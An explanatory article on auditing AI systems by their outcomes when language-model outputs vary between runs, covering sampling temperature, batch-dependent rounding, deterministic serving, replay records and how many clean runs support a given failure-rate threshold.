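# Auditing AI systems by their outcomes when the outputs cannot be reproduced

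## What an outcome-based audit is, and why AI outputs vary between runs

An outcome-based audit judges an AI system by what it produced or did. The auditor collects outputs or actions, marks each one acceptable or not, and draws a conclusion about the system from the marks. This assumes that the system's recorded behavior is a guide to how it will behave on other occasions. That assumption is weaker for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI agents, because they often give different answers to the same request.

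In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 trust dispute in a New York court, the beneficiary claimed that the trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. The beneficiary's expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but could not recall at the hearing what he had typed into it. So the court used three of its own computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021 would be worth. It got three different answers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and "a little more than $951,000.00".

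The spread is about $2,800, or 0.3%. The court accepted that the differences were not large, but thought that their mere existence cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. It went on to hold that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should face a *Frye* hearing, where a New York judge asks whether a method has general acceptance in its field. (The Copilot answers did not decide the case. The court had already rejected the expert's figures on other grounds, among them a start date more than three years too early.)

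Three answers to one question are enough to show that Copilot's output can vary, but they are weak evidence of how often it is right. The court did not work out the correct figure, so a program that returned the same wrong figure on all three machines would have passed the court's test.

### Outcomes, process and timing

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses a recent MIT Press book's definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An audit therefore needs a standard as well as data. It also needs some independence, so Diakopoulos prefers to call it evaluation or assurance when a product team checks its own work.

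When a shop lets an AI assistant handle refund requests, an auditor can examine either the process or the outcomes. An auditor of process reads the refund policy the shop gave the assistant, the test reports and the sign-off, and asks who knew what before launch. An auditor of outcomes checks the assistant's decisions to grant or refuse refunds against the policy. The shop can pass either audit and fail the other, since a careful team can still release an assistant that refuses valid claims. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that society needs audits of both the finished product and its development. Auditing outcomes has the advantage of requiring little access. Any audit of a model's behaviour requires at least its inputs and outputs, and an outsider can often see these without taking the developer's word for anything. However,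 the auditor learns only about the behaviour that appears in the sample.

Before release, the auditor chooses the inputs, can stage rare or dangerous situations, and can repeat each one at will. After release, the inputs come from real users, in their real proportions. Vadlamani and colleagues think that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after release, because users adapt, data drift and the surrounding software changes. They add that companies can engineer a good result on a known test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. But an auditor working after release has to decide which uses the audit covers, and usually has only one output for each request. Vadlamani and colleagues propose a statistical approach, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a deployed system breaks a stated constraint and reports the uncertainty of that estimate.

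### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

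| Next step | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64% of runs and denies the request in about 2%, even though the customer, message and scores are the same in every run. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software takes that token.

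Many providers do not offer that setting. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may set for Anthropic's model. Of the 205 models in the catalogue behind *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 gave no control over temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Some models accept the setting but do not apply it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models' performance on an economics exam, sent one prompt twice to DeepSeek's R1 with the temperature at zero. Both runs gave the same correct final answer, but the derivations differed token by token and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%.

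Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical outputs, even when the setting works as described. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating the exact same prompt at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced new text. Because temperature zero removes the random draw, the remaining variation must come from the model's arithmetic.

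*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation between runs to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A language model computes its scores from an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides each sum among the chip's cores, and therefore the order of the additions. Batch size varies with traffic, and a user cannot know how many other requests will share the batch, so from the user's side the answer depends on something like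 chance. The article shows that another common explanation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gives results identical to the last bit.

He's experiment shows roughly how large the effect is. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Ordinary commercial services add more variation of this kind. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM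 Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that the number and version of the chips also change a model's responses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different chips, and records how the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for a one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks.

With an agent, the request and everything around it often change between runs. An agent calls tools, such as a database search or a payment system, reads what they return, and continues from there. Between two runs, a row in the order database may change, someone may edit a web page, or a tool may time out and push the agent onto a fallback path. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random numbers prevents none of these changes. Agents also magnify the small differences described above. If one token changes a call to look up an order into a call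 to escalate the case, the agent receives a different reply and every later step starts from a different place. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query asks for "active" records in one run and "active" or "pending" ones in the next. The change to the query's text is trivial, but it can greatly change which records come back.

The provider may also replace or alter the model. Google deprecated its Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March 2026, so *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), a study of chatbots on a physics test, had to use the successor model when it repeated its measurements. That change was public, but model names do not always reveal a change. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) logged the model name returned with every response, and Mistral's was "mistral-large-latest", which does not identify a version. Unannounced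 changes are harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) mentions weeks of complaints from users that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had quietly got worse. Such complaints are a reason to investigate, but they do not show that the model changed, because a user who gets three bad answers in a week may have had bad luck with an unchanged model. Telling the two apart takes a statistical test.

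Any of these causes could explain the three Copilot figures in *Weber*. The opinion includes the question and the answers, but these are not enough to identify the cause.

### How a rounding difference changes an answer

Suppose the refund assistant has reached the word that settles the request, and only two tokens are in play: "approved", with a score of 2.00, and "declined", with 1.99. (The numbers are invented.) With two tokens, and the temperature at 1, the probability of the first depends only on the gap between the scores:

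*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)))

When approving the refund scores 2.00 and declining scores 1.99, the gap of 0.01 gives approval a probability of 0.5025. At temperature zero the assistant takes the higher score and approves the refund. If the same request is processed in a batch of a different size, rounding can change the approval score to 1.98. The gap becomes −0.01, the probability of approval falls to 0.4975, and the assistant declines. This shift of half a percentage point reverses the decision. It also changes the text that follows, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the assistant will now write reasons for a refusal.

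If the scores had been 8 and 2, the probability of "approved" would have been 0.9975. The same shift of 0.02 would have lowered it by about 0.005 percentage points, a hundredth as much, and the refund would have gone through either way.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on real models. They ran exam questions alongside changing sets of other questions, 50 times for each configuration, and tracked the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step until the texts diverged. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but converting them into probabilities damps the variation at the extremes, as in the example. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the size of the variation barely depended on the probability, although the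 formula alone would make a probability of 0.5 nearly three times as sensitive as one of 0.1. At most steps in a text, the likeliest token is well ahead of the others. About 90% of the tracked probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5%.

Fu and colleagues used small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and ran each on a single chip. They chose this setup as the best case for repeatability, so a large commercial system spread over many chips may well vary more. The amounts may differ in other systems, but the pattern should still hold because it follows from the formula.

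An auditor can expect reversals caused by rounding to cluster where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens. A long answer has more of these points than a short one, but many of the reversals are harmless. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" were close enough in probability that rounding could switch between them, and both are true.

### Cases, runs and failure rates

A case is one input or task together with the circumstances in which the system receives it. A run is one execution of the system on one case. Random sampling and batch arithmetic make runs of the same case come out differently. Server load is also a circumstance, but nobody outside the provider can see it, so an auditor has to treat it as chance. A change to the order database creates a new case, even if the customer's message is identical. An update to the model creates a new system, and the old outcomes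 may provide little evidence about it.

The per-case failure probability is the chance that a run on a given case fails. The failure rate is the share of all runs in use that fail. It is the average of the per-case probabilities, weighted by how often each case comes up.

Say the refund assistant handles 100 different cases, each once a month. On 98 of them it never fails. On one, a refund for a gift, it fails in half of all runs. On the last, a refund in a foreign currency, it always fails. The failure rate is (98 × 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 100, or 1.5%. In about half of all months, the record will show one failure on each of the last two cases, with nothing to show which case always fails and which fails half the time. In the other months, the gift refund goes through and looks as reliable as the 98 good cases. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* makes the same point about its own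 tests, where a single try cannot distinguish a model that is reliably wrong from one that is occasionally wrong. The failure rate also depends on how often each case comes up. If foreign-currency refunds came up ten times a month, the rate would be 10.5 out of 109, or 9.6%, although the assistant had not changed.

Three questions about a system like this are easily confused: whether anyone can regenerate the exact output in the record, how often the system fails, and whether that failure rate is acceptable. The court in *Weber* tested whether Copilot would repeat a figure and drew a conclusion about its accuracy. But the 1,000 texts about Feynman came in 80 versions, and every one of them had his birthplace right. With He's modified routines, the model would repeat a mistake in all 1,000 runs.

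Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure, and more data may not settle that. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The two sides judged the same outcomes by different measures of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false alarm rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending in every group.

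## Recording outputs and trying to reproduce them

Regenerating an output depends first on what was saved at the time. If the court in *Matter of Weber* had had the expert's exact wording, it could have repeated his request to Copilot, but it would have needed much more to regenerate his answer.

### What a record has to hold

A replay is an attempt to regenerate exactly the output in the record. A rerun is a fresh run on the same case, and its output may differ. For the refund assistant, a replay needs these items:

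| Item | What to keep | What the auditor loses without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact input | Every text the model received, including the shop's instructions and the earlier conversation | Any replay or rerun, and often the ability to judge the outcome at all |
| Model and software | The versions of the model and the program that serves it, the chips, the arrangement of agents | The ability to tell an update from chance when a rerun comes out differently |
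| Sampling settings and seed | The temperature, any other settings, and the number that starts the random sequence | An exact match, except by luck, at any temperature above zero |
| Tool responses | What each search, database or payment system returned | The ability to tell a bad decision from a sound decision on bad data |
| State of the surroundings | Orders, files, permissions and date at the time of the run | Knowledge of what the agent could see and what it changed |

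The customer's message is a small part of the input. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which proposes a replay protocol for agents in finance, also lists the tool definitions, the parser that reads the model's text, and the rule for when the agent stops. Under the protocol, the operator records both the sampling settings it requested and those sent to the provider. The protocol treats a seed as useful but not as a guarantee that a remote service will repeat its output, because the same random number can pick a different token if the probabilities have shifted.

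A model name is not enough to identify the system, because the responses also depend on which requests are batched together and which chips run the model, and a customer of a hosted service usually cannot record these. A description of how the developer trained the model cannot replace the saved model. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that even a developer who publishes the code, the data and everything else used to make the model cannot ensure that someone else will rebuild exactly the same one.

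An auditor can rerun an agent with live tools or with recorded tool responses. In a live rerun, the agent calls the tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from the data. In a controlled replay, the auditor supplies the recorded responses, which rules out a change in the data, but the agent may make a call that has no recorded response. Suppose the refund assistant originally looked up a delivery date and now asks for the payment method. The auditor needs a rule for such calls, for example to stop and count the replay as failed. The auditor also has to restore the database before each attempt, or the refund paid in the first attempt will still be there in the second.

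*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores the model's responses as well. It files each response under a hash of the full request, a short fingerprint that changes if the request changes. When the same request comes up again, the software returns the stored response instead of calling the model. The procedure is therefore certain to work, but it tests only whether the software around the model gets from the recorded responses to the recorded decision. An invented response would also pass, unless something else protected the log from tampering.

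Complete records are large and often contain personal data, so operators leave things out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety-analysis tool that logs the time, model, temperature, seed and length of every call, but by default keeps only hashes of the prompt and response. An auditor can use a hash to check whether a text supplied later is the original, but cannot recover the text from it. If nobody kept the text, the auditor cannot assess the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a record distinguish evidence the operator withheld from evidence the system never captured. An auditor can ask to see withheld evidence, and a refusal is worth reporting.

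Even a modest record can expose a false finding. Tetteh and colleagues saw their tool's coverage of safety principles jump in an exploratory test, but the jump did not reappear when they repeated the work with a fixed seed and temperature.

### Verdict, process and exact trace

If the refund assistant declines the same request again, the auditor has reproduced its verdict. If it also reads the same order and applies the same policy clause, the auditor has reproduced the process. The auditor has reproduced the exact trace only if every token matches, including those in the intermediate steps.

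Results at these levels can differ widely. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through an ordinary server under three different loads, with the temperature at zero. The text from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, changed on 790 problems (60%), while its final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). Which figure matters depends on the audit. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that to trace a decision in software development, it is enough to reconstruct what changed in the code and why the process accepted the change, without reproducing the same tokens.

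Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured reproducibility in four studies of financial decisions. One study varied the arrangement of agents, using a small open model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and 32 invented cases in credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing. Between one and 50 agents passed written reports down a chain, and only the last agent gave a verdict. Each of seven arrangements handled every case five times, for 1,120 runs in all. Han measured agreement as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict on each case, averaged over the cases.

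No case had the same exact trace in all five runs. Agreement on the verdict was 91% with one agent, fell to 75% with five, and rose again to 87.5% with 40. The rise looks like an improvement until one checks whether the system still treated different cases differently. For a group of cases with *L* permitted verdicts, where a share *q*ₗ of the cases gets verdict *l*, Han's measure is

*D* = −Σₗ *q*ₗ log *q*ₗ / log *L*

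This measure is 0 if every case gets the same verdict and 1 if the cases divide evenly between verdicts. Its average over the four groups fell from 0.32 with one agent to 0.09 with 40. With 40 agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, and a system that always escalates will give the same verdict each time a case is rerun.

In a further test at temperature zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each repeated its usual verdicts in every run. But the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases, so the record has to include how the agents were arranged as well as which model was used.

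The evidence on process is weaker. Han counted a process as reproduced if every stage mentioned the same numbers and the same possible actions in all five runs. A quarter of the cases met this standard with one agent, and none did with five or more. A longer chain has more stages that must all match, so some of this decline would occur even if each agent were just as consistent as in a shorter chain. The longer chains also involved more text and more calls, and Han cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the chain itself.

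### How deterministic serving works and what it costs

The modified routines that made all 1,000 Feynman texts identical are batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a chip, and a batch-invariant kernel does its additions in the same order whatever the batch. When a model processes 1,000 stored positions, for instance, an ordinary kernel may split them into four parts of 250 to keep the chip busy, and into a different number under a different load. The Thinking Machines version always cuts pieces of 256, giving three full pieces and one of 232, so the partial sums stay the same.

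Outputs can also be reproduced at temperatures above zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, computes random-looking noise from a seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed then always give the same token, though a different seed may give a different one.

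The kernels run more slowly because they give up shortcuts that depend on the batch. In the first demonstration by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Later that month, LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34%, but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The equivalent feature in vLLM, another serving program, is still in beta, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*.

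Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, keep the fast kernels and correct their output afterwards:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens, typically 32 to 64, in the ordinary way.
2. A verifier recomputes the whole stretch in one pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the verifier's token at that point, and discards the rest.
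4. It resumes from there, and the user sees only verified tokens.

This is practical because most stretches match, and checking many tokens at once is much faster than generating them one by one. In bulk tests, the server had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens. The method also largely avoids slowing requests that do not need a repeatable answer. With ten ordinary requests in progress, the test server produced 845 tokens a second, and an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode moved all eleven to the slow kernels and output fell to 415, compared with 911 under LLM-42.

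By November 2026, servers could also make every request repeatable with less slowdown than before. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine which kernel the server uses, and tunes them in advance to the expected traffic. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than an ordinary server, depending on the model, the serving program and the traffic. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the ordinary server, though the largest gaps come from tests in which requests arrived faster than those modes could handle them.

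In live traffic, the same team found LLM-42 15% to 20% slower than Detent even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers. When all requests did, LLM-42 took about four to five times as long. For long documents processed in bulk, LLM-42 was slightly faster when at most a fifth of requests needed repeatable answers. Detent's developers made the comparison and had to adapt LLM-42 to their own software, but in live tests their version performed within about 1% of the original.

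Detent's outputs match only when the deployment and the tuned values stay the same. An operator who retunes it for new traffic has to keep the old values, or later replays of earlier outputs may fail.

A server's deterministic mode may still give different results for identical requests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference deterministic if, on a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial random state yield identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach. They tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes, varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. The team's own engine,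 Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but ran slower than SGLang's mode.

The text is often the same even when the scores differ, so these tests are stricter than most audits need. An auditor should still regenerate some recent outputs on the actual model before treating a failed replay as suspicious.

### When the original system is gone

Deterministic serving cannot reproduce a decision if the operator no longer has the model that made it. In another study, Han gave the 32 invented cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days, three times per release, with the same instructions. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first on every case. The third gave a different usual verdict on three cases, each time a more cautious one, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The cases that differed in the fourth release were not the same ones,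 so an auditor could not use an overall agreement rate to identify which old decisions to re-examine.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the three changed verdicts if the other releases were as steady as Claude Opus 5, which gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs in a separate test. Chance remains possible in principle, because few verdicts changed and there were only three runs each. The provider had also withdrawn a control that a replay might need, so Opus 5 rejected any request that set the temperature to zero. Even when fixed to a dated release at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict once in 320 runs.

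Han also ran a study without a language model, which shows that a replay can fail even when nothing is random. The study compared two versions of a simple credit-scoring formula that used the same five facts about each applicant. Developers refit such formulas from time to time, and here the first version was fitted to 5,808 real applications for home-equity credit and the second to 7,745. On 1,937 further applications, the two versions ranked risk almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 23 applicants got different decisions from the two versions. Applicant 2270 scored 0.5580 under the first, above the 0.55 threshold for denial, but 0.5488 under the second, which led to a referral for review.

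Each version repeated its own decision on this applicant in all ten of its runs. An auditor with only the new version would see consistent decisions but could not reproduce the denial, and the new version's reasons for a referral would not explain why the old version denied the applicant. Han used the old version to reproduce the denial and test the reasons for it. Changing any one of three facts about the applicant brought the score below 0.55, as the stated reasons implied.

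Han therefore recommends keeping the model itself, along with the tool responses, settings, messages between agents and decision thresholds. If a provider will not hand over its model, the remaining options are to run a model locally or give the AI less authority.

### Whether an audit needs replay

Kumar's *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* argues that nobody can properly audit a system whose result stays uncertain once the record is fixed. Regulators and courts need to go back to one decision, reproduce it, check how it came about and challenge it, using only the information that existed at the time. If the same record could have led to approval or refusal, they cannot reconstruct the decision reliably. Kumar calls the requirement record-determinism. With *Y* for the result and *R* for the record, it is

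*H*(*Y* | *R*) = 0

which means that someone who knows the record has no uncertainty left about the result.

The requirement allows random sampling if the record captures the randomness. For example, at temperature 1, the customer-support agent looks up the order with probability 63.7% and escalates the case with probability 20.2%. Placed end to end, these probabilities cover the numbers from 0 to 0.637 for looking up the order and from 0.637 to 0.839 for escalating. If the record contains the scores and the random number drawn, say 0.700, anyone can work out that the agent escalated. The record must not include the result itself, because then any process would meet the requirement, even a coin toss whose outcome was logged.

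The argument holds for reconstructing a single decision. If a shop denies that its assistant wrote a certain refusal, a record that does not determine what the assistant wrote cannot settle the dispute. But many disputes about single decisions can be settled without reproducing the output. A customer who has the refusal, the refund policy and the order can show that the refusal was wrong.

An auditor can estimate a failure rate without replay. If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions against the policy and finds 30 wrong, the estimated failure rate is 3%, whether or not anyone can reproduce those 30. Kumar distinguishes replay audits from statistical audits, so the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its title.

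Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and forcing it to return one hides the others. For example, the customer-support agent denies the request in 1.9% of runs at temperature 1 but never at temperature zero. An auditor who tested it at zero could repeat the case 10,000 times without seeing a denial, although about one customer in 50 with that request would be denied in normal use.

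Joshi and colleagues report the same problem in safety tests, where deterministic runs underestimated the risk of rare but dangerous answers. They found these answers by drawing many samples and varying the prompts, so some of the difference may come from the new wordings. They want developers to aim for stable meaning and stable frequencies instead of identical outputs, so that each kind of answer comes up about as often on any server.

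This is a good reason not to estimate a failure rate from one fixed output per case. It is a weaker reason to avoid deterministic serving, because an auditor can still draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 different seeds, at the temperature customers get, and later regenerate any of them.

### What a successful replay proves

When a replay matches a long text token for token, the auditor has strong evidence that the recorded system produced it from the recorded input. If someone had edited the text afterwards or logged the wrong model, the two versions would almost certainly differ. A matching verdict is much weaker evidence, because a credit system that can only approve, refer or deny will often agree with a completely different system. A mismatch does not prove tampering, because on an ordinary server a difference in how requests are batched can be enough to change the output.

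An output's origin has no bearing on whether it was acceptable. The definition by Qin and colleagues leaves correctness out on purpose. Han's remaining study found a system that reproduced everything and decided nothing. It used 32 of the real credit applications, of which the older scoring formula had denied 12, referred ten and approved ten. The small Llama model handled each application five times in every arrangement. These are four of them:

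| Arrangement | Agreement on the verdict | Cases with identical traces | Most common verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call, temperature zero | 100% | 32 of 32 | Approve 32 |
| Ten agents, temperature zero | 98.1% | 21 of 32 | Deny 15, refer 15, approve 2 |
| Ten agents, temperature not set | 61.9% | 0 of 32 | Deny 19, refer 13 |
| Fifty agents, temperature not set | 74.4% | 0 of 32 | Deny 30, refer 2 |

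The single call at temperature zero repeated every verdict and every token, and it approved every applicant. A larger model might have distinguished between them, but a system that ignored the applications could get the same perfect repeatability score. Ten agents at temperature zero were slightly less repeatable and did distinguish between applicants, but that does not show that they lend better. The scoring formula is itself a model, so a verdict that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. An auditor would have to compare each arrangement's verdicts with who repaid to learn which one lends well.

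## Setting an acceptable failure rate and the number of outcomes needed to show it

The auditor who checked 1,000 refund decisions and found 30 wrong can report a failure rate of about 3%, but cannot yet say whether the assistant passes. That requires a claim that the sample could contradict, such as "The current version of the assistant refuses a valid refund in fewer than 1% of the requests that this shop's customers send, with 95% confidence." The claim specifies a kind of harm (refusing a valid refund), a population of uses (this shop's requests to this version), a confidence level (95%) and an acceptance threshold (1%), which is the highest acceptable failure rate.

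A sample is often too small to show whether a system meets the acceptable failure rate. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents, therefore allows a third verdict besides pass and fail. In its example, an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs, but after 50 runs its true success rate could still be as low as 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive" and more runs are needed.

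Each kind of harm needs its own threshold, because a single average failure rate doesn't show how severe the failures are. Suppose two versions of the refund assistant each fail on 100 of 10,000 requests. The first sends 100 curt replies, while the second sends 90 curt replies and gives 10 customers a stranger's home address. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but no shop would consider them equally good. Combining the harms in a weighted score doesn't solve this, because fewer curt replies could then offset more leaked addresses.

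### Where the threshold comes from

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers derive the requirement for a computer by analyzing the larger system around it. The shop could set its thresholds the same way. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a month and will tolerate 20 customers a month permanently losing a valid refund. If its appeals desk reverses 80% of wrong refusals, the assistant may wrongly refuse 100 requests a month, which gives a threshold of 1%. Nobody can reverse the leak of an address, so if the shop will tolerate one leak a year, the threshold for leaks is 1 in 120,000 requests.

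The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. An agent that goes wrong in one step out of 1,000 will go wrong somewhere in about 5% of 50-step tasks, so a per-step rate can make it look far safer than a per-task rate.

Simple arithmetic can justify a very strict threshold. Civil aviation requires each critical system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

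The arithmetic converts a tolerable amount of harm into a failure rate, but someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. That decision belongs to the operator, a regulator or the people who bear the harm. The auditor should make sure they decide before the results come in, because almost any system can pass if the threshold is chosen afterwards.

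### What a sample without failures shows

If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean sample unlikely, and the auditor can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the upper bound. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question:

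(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Medical statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs, all without failure | Exact upper bound | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
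| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

So 300 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and an auditor needs about 30,000 to support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. A system with a million uses a day could meet the stricter threshold and still fail nearly 100 times a day. For the shop's threshold on leaked addresses, 1 in 120,000, the auditor would need about 360,000 clean runs.

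The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many samples. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, about one in 20 samples of 300 outcomes would contain no failures, and the system would pass when it should not. The chance that a particular system with a clean sample is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

The upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes regulators' guidance that tells companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. The review warns that using the bound as an estimate in this way can make a side effect look more common than it is.

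The bound applies to the sampled population as a whole, and the bounds for its parts are weaker. If only 30 of the 300 requests involved a foreign currency, the auditor can conclude only that the assistant fails on fewer than about 10% of such requests.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, gets through 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it fails the test about one time in four. The usual remedy is to take a larger sample and allow a few failures. If some harm would occur even without the system, the auditor may also need a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* (2023) reports a painkiller safety study that planned for 1,250 patients, because finding no liver problems among them would have supported a rate below 2.4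 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group like this, so they added a comparison group of patients who received other painkillers.

### What one failure does to the sample

When one run fails, the auditor has to count the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, gives the number of samples required for a 5% threshold at 90% confidence. The same calculation gives the number for a 1% threshold at 95% confidence.

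| Failures seen | Runs needed for "below 5%", 90% confidence | Runs needed for "below 1%", 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

Permitting one failure raises the test for "below 1%" from 299 runs to 473, an increase of 58%. If an auditor plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then continues to 473 to apply the second row, a bad system gets two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of runs and the permitted failures beforehand. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) instead uses a bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops, though it is somewhat wider than the ordinary bound for the same number of runs.

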